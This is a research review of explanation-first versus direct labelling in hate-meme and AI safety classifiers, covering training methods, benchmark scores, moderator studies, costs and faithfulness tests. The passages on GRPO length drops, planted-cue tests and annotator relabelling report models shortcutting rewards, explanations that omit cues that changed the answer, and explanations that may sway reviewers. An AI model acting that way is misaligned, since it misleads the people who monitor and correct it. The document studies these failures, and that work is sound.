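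Before training, GPT-4o prepares a background text for every training meme. It receives the meme, the correct label and the group under attack, and writes one or two search queries for Wikipedia. It then uses the results to explain what the caption conveys, what the picture conveys and how the two combine. The training has three stages:

1. **Background knowledge.** The model learns through SFT to produce the meme's annotations and the background text.
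2. **Detection.** It learns through SFT to answer only "yes" or "no".
3. **Boundary cases.** The model scores all the training memes. Those on which it is least confident go into a round of DPO, with the correct label as the preferred output and the opposite label as the rejected one.

"Least confident" meant a probability below 0.6 for the 7B model and below 0.8 for the 3B model, which assigned lower probabilities to its answers overall. The next table gives macro F1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which ExPO-HM also used.

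| Training | Order | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Explanation-first | 70.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| SFT | Direct labelling | 75.2 | 78.4 | 77.7 |
| DPO | Direct labelling | 73.7 | 76.6 | 76.5 |
| ExPO-HM | Explanation-first | 81.1 | 82.3 | 78.7 |
| ProKDA | Direct labelling | 83.4 | 83.1 | 80.3 |

Xu and colleagues present ProKDA as explainable detection, but they measure its accuracy by prompting it for only a "yes" or "no". They prompt it separately for explanations, asking whether the meme is hateful and, if so, how the picture and text convey this, so the explanation follows the verdict. ProKDA is therefore a direct labeller that learned from explanations during training, much like the prompt-safety classifier that wrote its reasons after its verdicts.

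The researchers measured what each stage adds by training models with some of the stages left out. These are the macro F1 scores on Hateful Memes.

| Stages | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 60.2 |
| Background only | 68.4 | 74.6 |
| Detection only | 71.1 | 75.2 |
| Background and detection | 76.0 | 81.8 |
| Detection and boundary cases | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| All three | 80.2 | 83.4 |

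The version trained only on detection and boundary cases, without explanations or detailed categories, still scored 80.3 with the 7B model, level with RA-HMD and less than a point below ExPO-HM. The boundary stage accounts for about five of those points, although some of that gain may come from tuning the confidence threshold.

The boundary stage also made the model better at telling hateful memes from benign ones, not just more likely to answer "yes". The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that the 7B model's recall rose from about 63% to 73% of hateful memes, while it still flagged roughly 12% of benign ones.

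The background stage added another 3.1 points for the 7B model and 4.4 for the 3B model. It also gave the models extra information: the group under attack, facts from Wikipedia and GPT-4o's interpretation of the meme. Xu and colleagues did not test supplying the target group without the explanatory text, so the text may not account for the whole gain.

Their results do not establish that the two objectives interfere. The explanation-first SFT model learned from explanations whose writer already knew the label, which could lower its accuracy without any interference. The background stage also mixes the two objectives, because its target text contains both the label and the explanation, apparently with the label first. After that stage alone, the 7B model scored 74.6, while the model trained to put the same background text before the label scored 70.9. The comparison is inexact because the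 background stage also taught the target groups, but it suggests that the order matters more than the number of objectives.

Training on labels alone in the later stages did not make the explanations less sound. Human raters scored the explanations' soundness at an average of 2.1 out of 5 for the untrained model, 3.5 after the background stage and 3.7 at the end.

### Rewarding the label and the explanation together

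Two systems from another group instead reward the label and the explanation in the same stage. *Can Thinking Models Think to Detect Hateful Memes?* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, in which Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking writes private reasoning, then the label, then an explanation that a moderator would see. The label can therefore depend on the reasoning but not on the explanation.

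The model is first trained on labels and explanations with SFT, then with GRPO. Correct format accounts for up to 50% of the reward and the correct label for 40%. The remaining 10% is split equally between keeping the explanation to about 100 words and matching a reference text closely. Accuracy reached 81.2%, up from 79.9% for the group's earlier system. The test set has 2,000 memes, 750 of them hateful, so these figures are not comparable with ExPO-HM's scores on 1,000 memes.

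| Content of the SFT stage | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| No SFT stage | Not applicable | 76.8% |
| Labels and explanations | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| Also attack types and target groups | 78.1% | 81.1% |
| Also step-by-step reasoning by GPT-4.1 | 79.2% | 81.2% |

GPT-4.1's reasoning added 1.1 points before reinforcement learning and 0.1 afterwards. During training, the model's outputs became much shorter as its reward rose. Kmainasi and colleagues regard this as a shortcut that lets the model get the reward without reasoning. Li and colleagues saw similar sudden drops in length in image classification and took them as a sign that the task did not need reasoning.

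The group's second system also rewards the model for keeping its reasoning above a minimum length, which tests the first reading. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy rose from 81.2% to 82.0%. That is 16 more correct memes out of 2,000, which could be due to chance. The paper's significance tests compare each GRPO model with the SFT model it started from, so they do not cover the effect of the length reward.

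No direct labeller was trained in the same way as either system. The closest is a similar Qwen model that was trained only on labels and outputs only a class. It reached 78.0%, but it had neither detailed categories nor reinforcement learning, and the lack of either could account for the difference.

On a set of Arabic memes with four classes, including propaganda, the same kind of classifier was more accurate than the reasoning system (76.6% compared with 72.6%). Their macro F1 scores were almost equal (0.594 and 0.597) because the reasoning system did relatively better on the rarer classes.

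Kmainasi and colleagues also trained the model further on unlabelled memes, using the majority vote among its own answers as the label. Macro F1 on the Arabic memes rose to 0.612. On Hateful Memes, recall for hateful memes fell from 72.9% to 64.4%, because the votes reinforced the model's existing tendency to answer "not hateful".

### Shared ingredients and gains available without explaining

The meme detectors agree on much of their training and differ most in what comes before the label.

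| System | Early training | Later training | Text before the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExPO-HM | Attack types and target groups, with definitions | GRPO with a reward for well-placed confidence | Explanation |
| ProKDA | Target groups and background text, then yes or no | DPO on uncertain memes | None |
| Kmainasi and colleagues | Labels, attack types, target groups, explanations and reasoning | GRPO with rewards for label, format and explanation | Private reasoning |

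All of them begin with supervised training on something more detailed than the labels "hateful" or "benign", and then train the model to prefer right answers over wrong ones. Without the supervised stage, the first Kmainasi system lost about four points. *GenCLS++* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to text classification, also reports that prior supervised training strongly affects the final result. The image classifiers did well without this stage, but they chose from a list of ordinary class names and did not have to learn a moderation policy.

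A direct labeller can use most of these ingredients. For example, ProKDA's boundary stage needs only labels and the model's own confidence. ProKDA's background stage suggests that training on explanations can help even if the model never writes one before its label.

The evidence that writing the explanation first adds accuracy is much weaker. ProKDA has the highest scores on the three shared datasets without writing an explanation first, and in the closest controlled comparison, which used photographs, writing one first lowered accuracy. That result may not apply to memes, which depend more on implied meaning and outside knowledge than photographs of cars and flowers do. To find out, researchers would have to give two copies of a meme detector the same early training and then run GRPO on both, with only one writing an explanation first.

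## Changing policies, human review and running costs

A service may want explanations even if they don't improve accuracy. Its rules may change faster than it can retrain a classifier, or its moderators may need reasons for the labels they check. But every explanation takes time and money to produce.

### Classifiers that read the policy

A conventional safety classifier is trained on thousands of examples that people have labelled under a policy, without being given the policy itself. It infers the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common. When the policy changes, the developer needs new labels and has to retrain the classifier.

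OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, that take a written policy along with the content, reason about how the policy applies, and then give a label. A video-game forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and revise it the same day, without any model training. The models follow the design of Safety Reasoner, an internal system that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to match human experts' judgments.

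The scores below come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the multi-policy test, each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it gave the right label for every policy.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, OpenAI moderation data | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
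| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the policy training | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The multi-policy figures look low because an answer counts as correct only if it is right on every policy. With ten policies and independent errors, a score of 46.3% would correspond to about 93% accuracy on each policy.

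All of these models reason before they label, so the table does not compare them with direct labelling. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. *BARRED* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about models that read policies at run time, and proposes training a model for each policy on synthetic examples instead. OpenAI recommends its approach for new or fast-changing harms, for developers with too few examples to train a classifier, and for uses where good, explainable labels matter more than speed.

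### GuardReasoner and its label-only baseline

A model can explain before labelling without reading a policy. GuardReasoner, whose training data several of the studies above reused, receives only general instructions and the conversation. To train it, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write the reasoning for about 127,000 examples, given their correct labels, and fine-tuned Llama models on the result. They then applied DPO to examples on which the models gave both right and wrong answers, with more weight on those the models usually got wrong.

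The table gives F1 for three tasks: detecting harmful prompts, detecting harmful responses and detecting refusals. Only GuardReasoner explains first.

| Model | Prompts | Responses | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B | 81.1 | 81.2 | 90.0 | 84.1 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.0 | 78.0 | 89.9 | 82.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68.5 | 65.0 | 56.3 | 63.3 |
| Label-only 8B, trained on one of the source datasets | 74.3 | 74.7 | 87.7 | 78.9 |
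| Label-only 8B, trained on all four source datasets | 66.1 | 79.8 | 56.6 | 67.5 |

GuardReasoner scores 16.6 points higher than the label-only model trained on the same four datasets, but that model is a poor baseline. Its F1 on refusals fell by 31 points when Liu and colleagues added the other three datasets, so the mixture of labels probably caused much of the gap. Na later trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on GuardReasoner's data with and without the explanations, and average F1 was 81.4 either way. A smaller T5 model scored 7 points higher without the explanations.

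Liu and colleagues also argue that reasoning helps GuardReasoner detect kinds of harm outside a fixed list. They support this with an example but do not test it by changing the rules.

### Tests with new rules

In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) tested how the Chinese company Ant Group's moderation model for text and images handles new rules. The model, also called SingGuard, reads the policy at run time and can label directly or check the rules one by one in writing. In its hybrid mode, it explains only when it is unsure. The test has four groups of 500 examples, and in two of them the new rules reverse the label the default policy would give.

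| Label under the default and new rules | Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model | SingGuard, direct | SingGuard, explains | SingGuard, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, still unsafe | 52.4% | 76.4% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| Safe, still safe | 94.4% | 89.2% | 91.6% | 91.3% |
| Unsafe, now safe | 73.8% | 68.0% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| Safe, now unsafe | 38.0% | 54.2% | 57.0% | 56.3% |
| Average | 64.7% | 72.0% | 74.2% | 73.8% |

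Explaining raised SingGuard's average accuracy by 2.2 points and took 17 times as long (7.28 seconds per example compared with 0.43). It helped most when the new rules reversed the label. But explaining alone does not make a model follow new rules. GuardReasoner-VL, a version of GuardReasoner for images, scored 61.2%, lower than the general model.

Average accuracy can fail to show that a model ignores the policy. If each image appears once under a policy that forbids it and once under one that allows it, such a model gets half the labels right. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) therefore gives credit only when a model labels the image correctly under both policies, so a model that ignores the policy scores zero.

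In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) at the bank Capital One test a small model of the same name, built on Google's Gemma 4. It can label directly, explain its verdict on every policy, or choose which verdicts to explain. The researchers set aside 20 content categories for testing before generating any policies, so none of the test policies appeared in training. The table gives macro F1 on the unseen policies, with average output length and time per example.

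| Model | F1 | Output tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, fixed categories | 73.7% | 3 | 0.8 |
| DynaGuard 8B, no explanation first | 79.6% | 58 | 2.3 |
| DynaGuard 8B, explanation-first | 79.4% | 151 | 6.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 86.7% | 199 | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium effort | 86.6% | 570 | 22.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 77.7% | 1,600 | 63.0 |
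| AdaGuard, direct | 86.6% | 116 | 2.6 |
| AdaGuard, explains every verdict | 88.2% | 1,069 | 11.6 |
| AdaGuard, chooses when to explain | 88.2% | 669 | 7.5 |

Training a model to read policies seems to matter more than having it explain. AdaGuard did almost as well as gpt-oss-safeguard without writing reasoning, and explaining added only 1.6 points. For DynaGuard, another model that reads policies at run time, explaining added nothing. But AdaGuard had an advantage because the same automated process wrote its training policies and the test policies. Language models also generated the verdicts counted as correct, along with written reasoning, which could favour models that reason in a similar way.

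Explaining helped mainly on hard cases, which the researchers identified by how often three other models gave conflicting verdicts. Explaining raised the Gemma model's F1 on these cases by 7 to 9 points before the reinforcement learning stage. It raised the F1 of a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model from 21.8% to 44.9% after all the training. On easy cases, it made little difference to either model.

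A service can also retrain a direct labeller when its rules change. Na's small classifier reached an average F1 of 81.4 with a quarter of GuardReasoner's data and 82.9 with all of it. A quarter is still about 32,000 examples, which someone has to label under the new rules.

### Whether explanations help moderators

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues tested explanations on 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), they describe how each moderator judged 2,400 posts, 800 in each of three settings:

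- **Post only.** The moderator saw no explanation.
- **Generic explanation.** The moderator also saw the text of the rule that the post supposedly broke.
- **Structured explanation.** Coloured tags marked the relevant words. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, "immigrants" would carry the tag for the target and "are parasites" the tag for a dehumanising comparison.

The order of the settings varied between moderators. To imitate an imperfect classifier, the researchers chose harmless posts for 10% of the sample and gave another 10% a wrong explanation. The other 80% were hateful posts with correct explanations.

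Structured explanations saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post (standard error 0.32), or 7.4% of the average 18.14 seconds. Generic explanations had no measurable effect. Nine moderators became significantly faster with structured explanations and three became slower. All three had started with that setting, so they may still have been getting used to the posts, which differed from their usual work. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the structured explanations.

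The explanations were tags taken from human annotations. The best model then available for producing them had an F1 of only 53%, so the experiment measures the value of good explanations rather than those a classifier could have written. Free-text explanations from a meme detector may save moderators less time, since ExPO-HM's averaged only 2.2 out of 4 for helpfulness. The same explanation also helps a moderator equally whether it was written before or after the label.

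### Whether reviewers accept wrong labels

A persuasive explanation could lead a reviewer to approve a mistake. Calabrese and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which wrong explanations changed crowdworkers' minds about whether a post was hateful. They add that crowdworkers often change their minds about a post even without new information, which could account for part of the effect.

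The researchers' own moderators were no less accurate when they saw explanations, even when a harmless post was wrongly presented as a violation or a hateful post had a wrong explanation. The researchers had told these experienced staff to judge the post rather than the explanation, so the result may not apply to new moderators or to people who approve hundreds of labels an hour from a system they trust.

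The relabelling exercise in *GuardReasoner* carries a higher risk that the model persuaded the annotators. Liu and colleagues took cases where GuardReasoner disagreed with a dataset's label and showed three annotators its answer and explanation. Measured against the annotators' new labels, GuardReasoner's F1 on harmful prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9. Some of the original labels were probably wrong, because the score of GPT-4o with chain of thought also rose, from 78.0 to 81.3. But nobody relabelled the same cases without seeing GuardReasoner's explanation, so the exercise cannot show how much of the increase came from correcting mistakes and how much from persuading the annotators.

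### Tokens and delay for a million items a day

The table compares the cost of three output lengths under these illustrative assumptions:

- The content and instructions take up 500 tokens, and the label takes two.
- The model reads the input in 0.1 seconds and writes 50 tokens per second.
- A million input tokens cost $0.10 and a million output tokens cost $0.40.

| | Direct labelling | 50-token explanation | 1,000-token explanation |
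|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per day | 2 million | 52 million | 1,002 million |
| All tokens per day | 502 million | 552 million | 1,502 million |
| Delay per item | 0.14 seconds | 1.14 seconds | 20.14 seconds |
| Average items in progress at once | 1.6 | 13 | 233 |
| Cost per day | $51 | $71 | $451 |

The short explanation adds only 10% to total tokens but makes each item take eight times as long. The delay matters most when a user is waiting for a post to appear. If the check can happen after publication, a delay of even 20 seconds may be acceptable.

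A written policy also adds to the input. Examples in the benchmark used in *LPG* (2026) come with 13.8 rules on average and as many as 91. Unless the service can reuse the model's processing of the policy from one item to the next, a 2,000-token policy would add $200 a day to every column of the table, and the short explanation would then add only 8% to the bill.

Real systems process many items at once, so computing time grows more slowly than output length. Liu and colleagues measured 260 output tokens per item for GuardReasoner 8B and 17 for the label-only version, about 15 times as many. Average processing time on one H100 chip was only about 2.6 times as long, at 35.8 milliseconds per item instead of 13.9. For a million items, that is 9.9 hours of chip time instead of 3.9.

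Na estimates that a reasoning model needs about 100 times as much computation as a small label-only classifier. This is probably too high, because it counts every new token as a fresh pass over the whole input, whereas standard software stores earlier results and processes only the new token. Liu and colleagues found that the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner took about three times as long to process inputs as the label-only version of the same size.

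OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some of its launches. To limit compute use, it runs small, fast classifiers to pick out content in areas such as biology and self-harm, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that content.

### Supplying both a label and an explanation

The cheapest design is to label everything directly and write an explanation only when someone asks for one, as Na suggests. If moderators review 1% of the million items, explaining those 10,000 items in 50 tokens each would cost about 70 cents a day under the assumptions above, including reading the items again. If the explanations saved as much time as those in the Snapchat experiment, they would save 3.7 of the roughly 50 hours that the reviews take.

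In this design, the explanation comes after the label, so it cannot correct the label. The model has to justify the label even if it is wrong, and may do so convincingly. If a separate model writes the explanation, its reasons may have nothing to do with how the classifier chose the label.

**A separate classification head.** *CLSGen* (Yoon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a small classifier to a language model. The classifier uses the model's internal state just before the explanation starts to output a probability. The language model then writes an explanation followed by a label in words. The model learns both tasks at once by training on the sum of their losses.

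The researchers trained the model on explanations as well as labels because training on labels alone damaged its writing. By the 13th pass through the data, it was producing strings of meaningless syllables. To get the explanations, they had another model label each example up to five times without seeing the correct answer, and kept the first explanation that led to the right label. They dropped examples that model never labelled correctly. This removed some of the deaths from the training data, where they were already rare.

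The tasks were to predict death within 30 or 90 days of leaving hospital and to judge whether a study's abstract supports a medical claim. The table compares CLSGen's ROC-AUC with those of a small convolutional network trained only on labels and of a vote over ten answers from the untrained language model. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between CLSGen's two labels and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

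| Task | Convolutional network | Vote | CLSGen | Agreement between CLSGen's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 0.858 | 0.746 | 0.859 | 0.61 |
| Death within 90 days | 0.836 | 0.716 | 0.857 | 0.61 |
| Support for a medical claim | 0.853 | 0.938 | 0.946 | 0.87 |

CLSGen provides a usable probability without waiting for the text, but its two labels can disagree. A doctor might see a high probability of death next to an explanation of why the patient will survive. As with label-first output, the explanation cannot improve the probability. Yoon and colleagues did not compare CLSGen with the same language model trained only on labels, so we don't know whether learning to explain made the probabilities better or worse.

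**Explaining only uncertain cases.** SingGuard's hybrid mode first labels an item "safe" or "unsafe" and stops if the model is confident enough in the label. Otherwise, it writes out a check of the item against the rules and may change its answer. The hybrid mode averaged 0.67 seconds per example, which suggests that it explained only about 4% of the examples, if they were similar to those used to time the other modes. It kept about 85% of the accuracy gain from explaining everything. For a million items, explaining 5% of them in 1,000 tokens each would produce 52 million output tokens, the same as explaining every item in 50 tokens.

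AdaGuard instead learns when to explain. During GRPO, whenever the model explains a verdict, the researchers also sample a direct answer to the same case. An explanation earns the highest reward when it corrects a wrong direct answer and the heaviest penalty when it makes a right one wrong. Without this comparison, the model soon explained almost every case. Late in training, AdaGuard explained the cases it had picked out as difficult. Explanations corrected the verdict in about 23% of these cases and made it wrong in about 17%, a net gain of only about 6 percentage points.

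Selective explanation does not correct confident mistakes. If SingGuard assigns a 99% probability to a harmful post being safe, it labels the post without checking it against the rules, and a moderator who later reviews the post finds no explanation. Bai and colleagues warn that the model's confidence may also become less reliable on unfamiliar content. A service that needs high recall at a 1% false positive rate may need separate thresholds for direct labels and for labels given after an explanation. Explanations tend to push scores towards 0 or 1, so a score of 0.95 may carry a different risk of error in each case.

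## What an explanation shows about how the label was reached

An auditor who reads a classifier's explanations usually wants to know whether they describe what produced the labels. Suppose that a classifier has learned that memes with a certain website's watermark are usually hateful, and that it labels the dog meme "hateful" because of the watermark. Its explanation may have any of three separate properties:

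- **Plausible.** A human reader finds the explanation convincing. "The caption likens men to animals, which is dehumanising" is plausible.
- **Consistent with its label.** The explanation supports the label. "This is a harmless pun about dogs" is inconsistent with "hateful".
- **Faithful.** The explanation reflects what produced the label. "The meme has that website's watermark" is faithful, although a moderator would reject it as a reason.

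The explanation about dehumanising is plausible and consistent, but not faithful.

A reader can judge plausibility and consistency from the text, but not faithfulness. Some explanations are inconsistent with their labels. In tests by Liang and colleagues, one fine-tuned model correctly chose "air traffic" as the purpose of some orange vehicles at an airport, then described them as passenger shuttles. ExPO-HM's human raters found that every label followed from its explanation, but their ratings don't measure faithfulness.

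An implausible explanation can be a warning that the label is wrong. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators rated explanations of hate-speech flags on five-point scales. Explanations of mistaken flags scored lower on content, even when they were fluent. But the warning can fail. An expert approved the dementia explanations, yet using them in training lowered accuracy.

*HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) gives explanations of hate speech a single score based on whether the explanation states a clear conclusion, whether the words it quotes contributed to the label, whether it names the protected group, and whether these parts fit together. Human judgments agreed closely with the scores, which supports using them to assess the quality of an argument. This agreement cannot confirm that the quoted words contributed to the label, because a person reading the text cannot see what caused the label.

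### What the order settles

An explanation written after the label cannot have caused the label, but it can still be faithful. If the model answered "hateful" because of the comparison of men with dogs, a later explanation that names that comparison is faithful.

An explanation written before the label may have influenced the label, but the model may also have selected the label before writing anything. Camburu and colleagues avoided part of this problem in ExplainThenPredict, where the label network received only the explanation. The network that wrote the explanation could still have found the label through a shortcut and produced text to match.

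They also tested one such shortcut by training networks on the hypothesis without the premise. On the first 100 test pairs, the network that predicted labels got 66 right, but the network that wrote explanations got only about seven right. For these small networks, a correct explanation was therefore some evidence that the network had used both sentences. It is probably weaker evidence for a large language model, which can often write a good explanation for a label it reached in some other way.

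Liang and colleagues tested two vision-language models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, and counted how often the answer stayed the same when they reversed the order of answer and explanation. They then fine-tuned the models on both orders, using the same explanations. The table shows F1 for recognising that a text contradicts an image, and accuracy for choosing which of two images fits a caption when the second image is correct.

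| Model and task | Explanation-first | Label-first | Same answer in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, contradictions, before training | 79.2 | 52.1 | 58.1% |
| Qwen, contradictions, after training | 87.4 | 88.4 | 93.5% |
| LLaVA, second image, before training | 0.8 | 0.8 | 98.7% |
| LLaVA, second image, after training | 50.5 | 65.0 | 52.5% |

When a model gives the same answer whether it explains before or after labelling, Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that its explanations reflect its reasoning. But a model that ignores its explanations will also give the same answer both times. Before training, LLaVA almost always chose the first image, so its answers agreed nearly every time, though nearly all were wrong. Qwen's higher agreement after training may only reflect higher accuracy, since two sets of mostly correct answers must largely match.

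Disagreement between explaining first and labelling first is more informative than agreement. Before training, Qwen's answers on contradictions differed between the two orders in more than 40% of cases, and its F1 was 27 points higher when it explained first, so writing the explanation first must have changed many of those labels. An experimenter can run the same order twice to find out how much disagreement comes from random token choices.

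### Cutting the explanation short

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests when a model's answer becomes fixed. The researchers had a 175-billion-parameter model reason about multiple-choice questions, then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the answer changed, the original answer depended on the missing part.

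In another test, they had a second model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. The table shows roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over the possible positions of the cut or the mistake.

| Task | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
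| Logic (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| Easy science (ARC) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning can change answers without making them more accurate. On the logic questions, many answers depended on the reasoning, but accuracy rose by only about one point. Evidence that explanations influence a classifier's labels is therefore not evidence that they improve them.

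If a label stays the same when the whole explanation is removed, the model did not need that text to reach it, though the explanation may still accurately describe how the model chose. If the label changes only when the last sentence is removed, the result is also hard to interpret, because that sentence usually states the answer and the model may just copy it. Chegini and colleagues used the same kind of test to measure how confidence rises token by token in safety classifiers, so a rise near the end of the explanation is ambiguous for the same reason.

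Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the model was using the explanation in a way readers could not see. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots was no more accurate than answering directly, so extra computation alone did not explain the benefit. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which is evidence against a hidden code in the choice of words. The result for dots may not apply to newer models, since Gekhman and colleagues found that meaningless filler raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on factual questions. There, some of the useful computation happened while the model wrote text that did not describe it.

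The larger model also relied less on its reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. More recently, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Corrupted and borrowed explanations

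If inserting a mistake into an explanation changes the label, this shows that the label depends on the explanation, most clearly when the new label is the one the mistake implies. One question from Lanham and colleagues asks for 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%.

If a mistake is planted in the explanation and the label does not change, the model may have ignored the explanation or noticed the mistake and corrected for it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, point out that users would often want the model to ignore a planted mistake, even though the written reasoning then does not account for the answer.

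Cox and colleagues tested five small models on yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a social interaction is acceptable or a statement contains an anachronism. For each model and task, they took 50 correct outputs and replaced the explanation with either dots or a version that implied the opposite answer. Dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 model-task combinations. Misleading explanations changed more than half of every model's answers on the anachronism task, where dots had changed no more than 20%.

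A model can follow an explanation that it does not need to reach its label, so an auditor needs two tests. Giving the model a misleading explanation tests whether the text can override the label, and removing the explanation tests whether the model needs it to reach that label.

An experimenter can also use an explanation that the model wrote for another input. Suppose a model labels 50 memes hateful and 50 benign. The experimenter gives each meme the explanation from another meme, chosen at random, and the model labels all 100 again. For 85 memes, the new label matches the one that the borrowed explanation supports.

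That overstates the dependence, because about half of the borrowed explanations will support the label that the model gave in the first place.

| Text before the label | Memes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed explanation that supports the original label | 50 | 50 labels match the explanation |
| Borrowed explanation that supports the opposite label | 50 | 35 labels match the explanation |
| Dots, for the 50 memes in the row above | 50 | 5 labels change |

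Only the 50 conflicting cases are informative, and the label follows the borrowed explanation in 35 of them, or 70%. Five of those labels change even when dots replace the explanation, so the content of the borrowed text accounts for a net change of about 30 labels, or 60%. Camburu and colleagues' label network would follow the borrowed explanation in nearly all 50 cases, because the explanation is its only input.

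The result can understate how much the model relies on its own explanations if it ignores a borrowed one that doesn't match the picture, such as a description of dogs paired with a picture of a skunk. The result can also overstate this reliance in ordinary use, since a model may follow any argument placed before the label. Even a score of 100% would not show why the model writes one explanation rather than another. In the watermark example, the watermark could lead the model to write about dehumanising, and that text could then lead it to answer "hateful".

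### Planted cues

Experimenters can plant a cue to test whether an explanation leaves out something that influenced the label. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a different answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses the statement that a Stanford professor thinks a certain option is right. If the model switches to the cued answer, the cue probably caused the switch, and the experimenters check whether the explanation mentions it.

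Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in where the correct answers appeared in the worked examples. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their explanations gave other reasons and did not mention the bias.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of cue in exam questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extends it to 12 open-weight reasoning models and summarises the earlier results. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) compares reasoning models with ordinary ones. The table shows how often a model mentioned a cue that had changed its answer.

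| Model | Study | Cue mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning DeepSeek model | Chua and Evans | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chua and Evans | 59% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | 89.9% |

The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 differ by 20 points, so the rate depends on more than the model. The choice of cue and the scoring method also affect it. When Young scored the same 10,276 explanations in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 points.

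An explanation that mentions the cue may still be unfaithful, because a model can compare its finished answer with the cue in a last check even if the cue had no effect on its reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that leaving out the cue does not make the whole explanation unfaithful. The cue may have decided between two options while the stated reasons also contributed. The test does not show whether explanations are faithful on inputs where the cue did not change the answer.

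How often models appear to acknowledge the cue also depends on which text the experimenter checks. Using a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of private reasoning but only about 28.6% of the answer text shown to users. Young concludes that the models suppress the information, though a short answer also has less room for it. Kmainasi and colleagues' meme detector, for example, writes private reasoning, then the label, then an explanation for the moderator. An auditor who sees only that explanation may miss influences mentioned in the private reasoning.

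The studies in the table used exam questions. To run a similar test for moderation, researchers could add a note saying that a senior moderator has already cleared the post, then check whether the explanation mentions the note whenever the label changes to "benign".

### Reading the label before the explanation

If a model settles on a label before it explains, its activations may already contain that label. Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the explanation. They averaged them separately for inputs that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the two averages as a probe. The probe scores a new input by how closely its activations align with that difference. The ranges below cover the five models.

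| Task | ROC-AUC for predicting the model's final answer | Change in accuracy from explaining first |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | −10.4 to +11.8 points |
| Acceptable social behaviour | 0.993 to 0.998 | −1.4 to +2.6 points |
| Plausible statements about sport | 0.808 to 0.961 | +7.4 to +11.2 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | −0.2 to +24.2 points |

Judging social behaviour is the task most like content moderation. On that task, the probe predicted the final answer almost perfectly and explaining barely changed accuracy, which is consistent with the answers being set before the explanation. On logical deduction, the probe predicted less well and explaining produced some large gains in accuracy.

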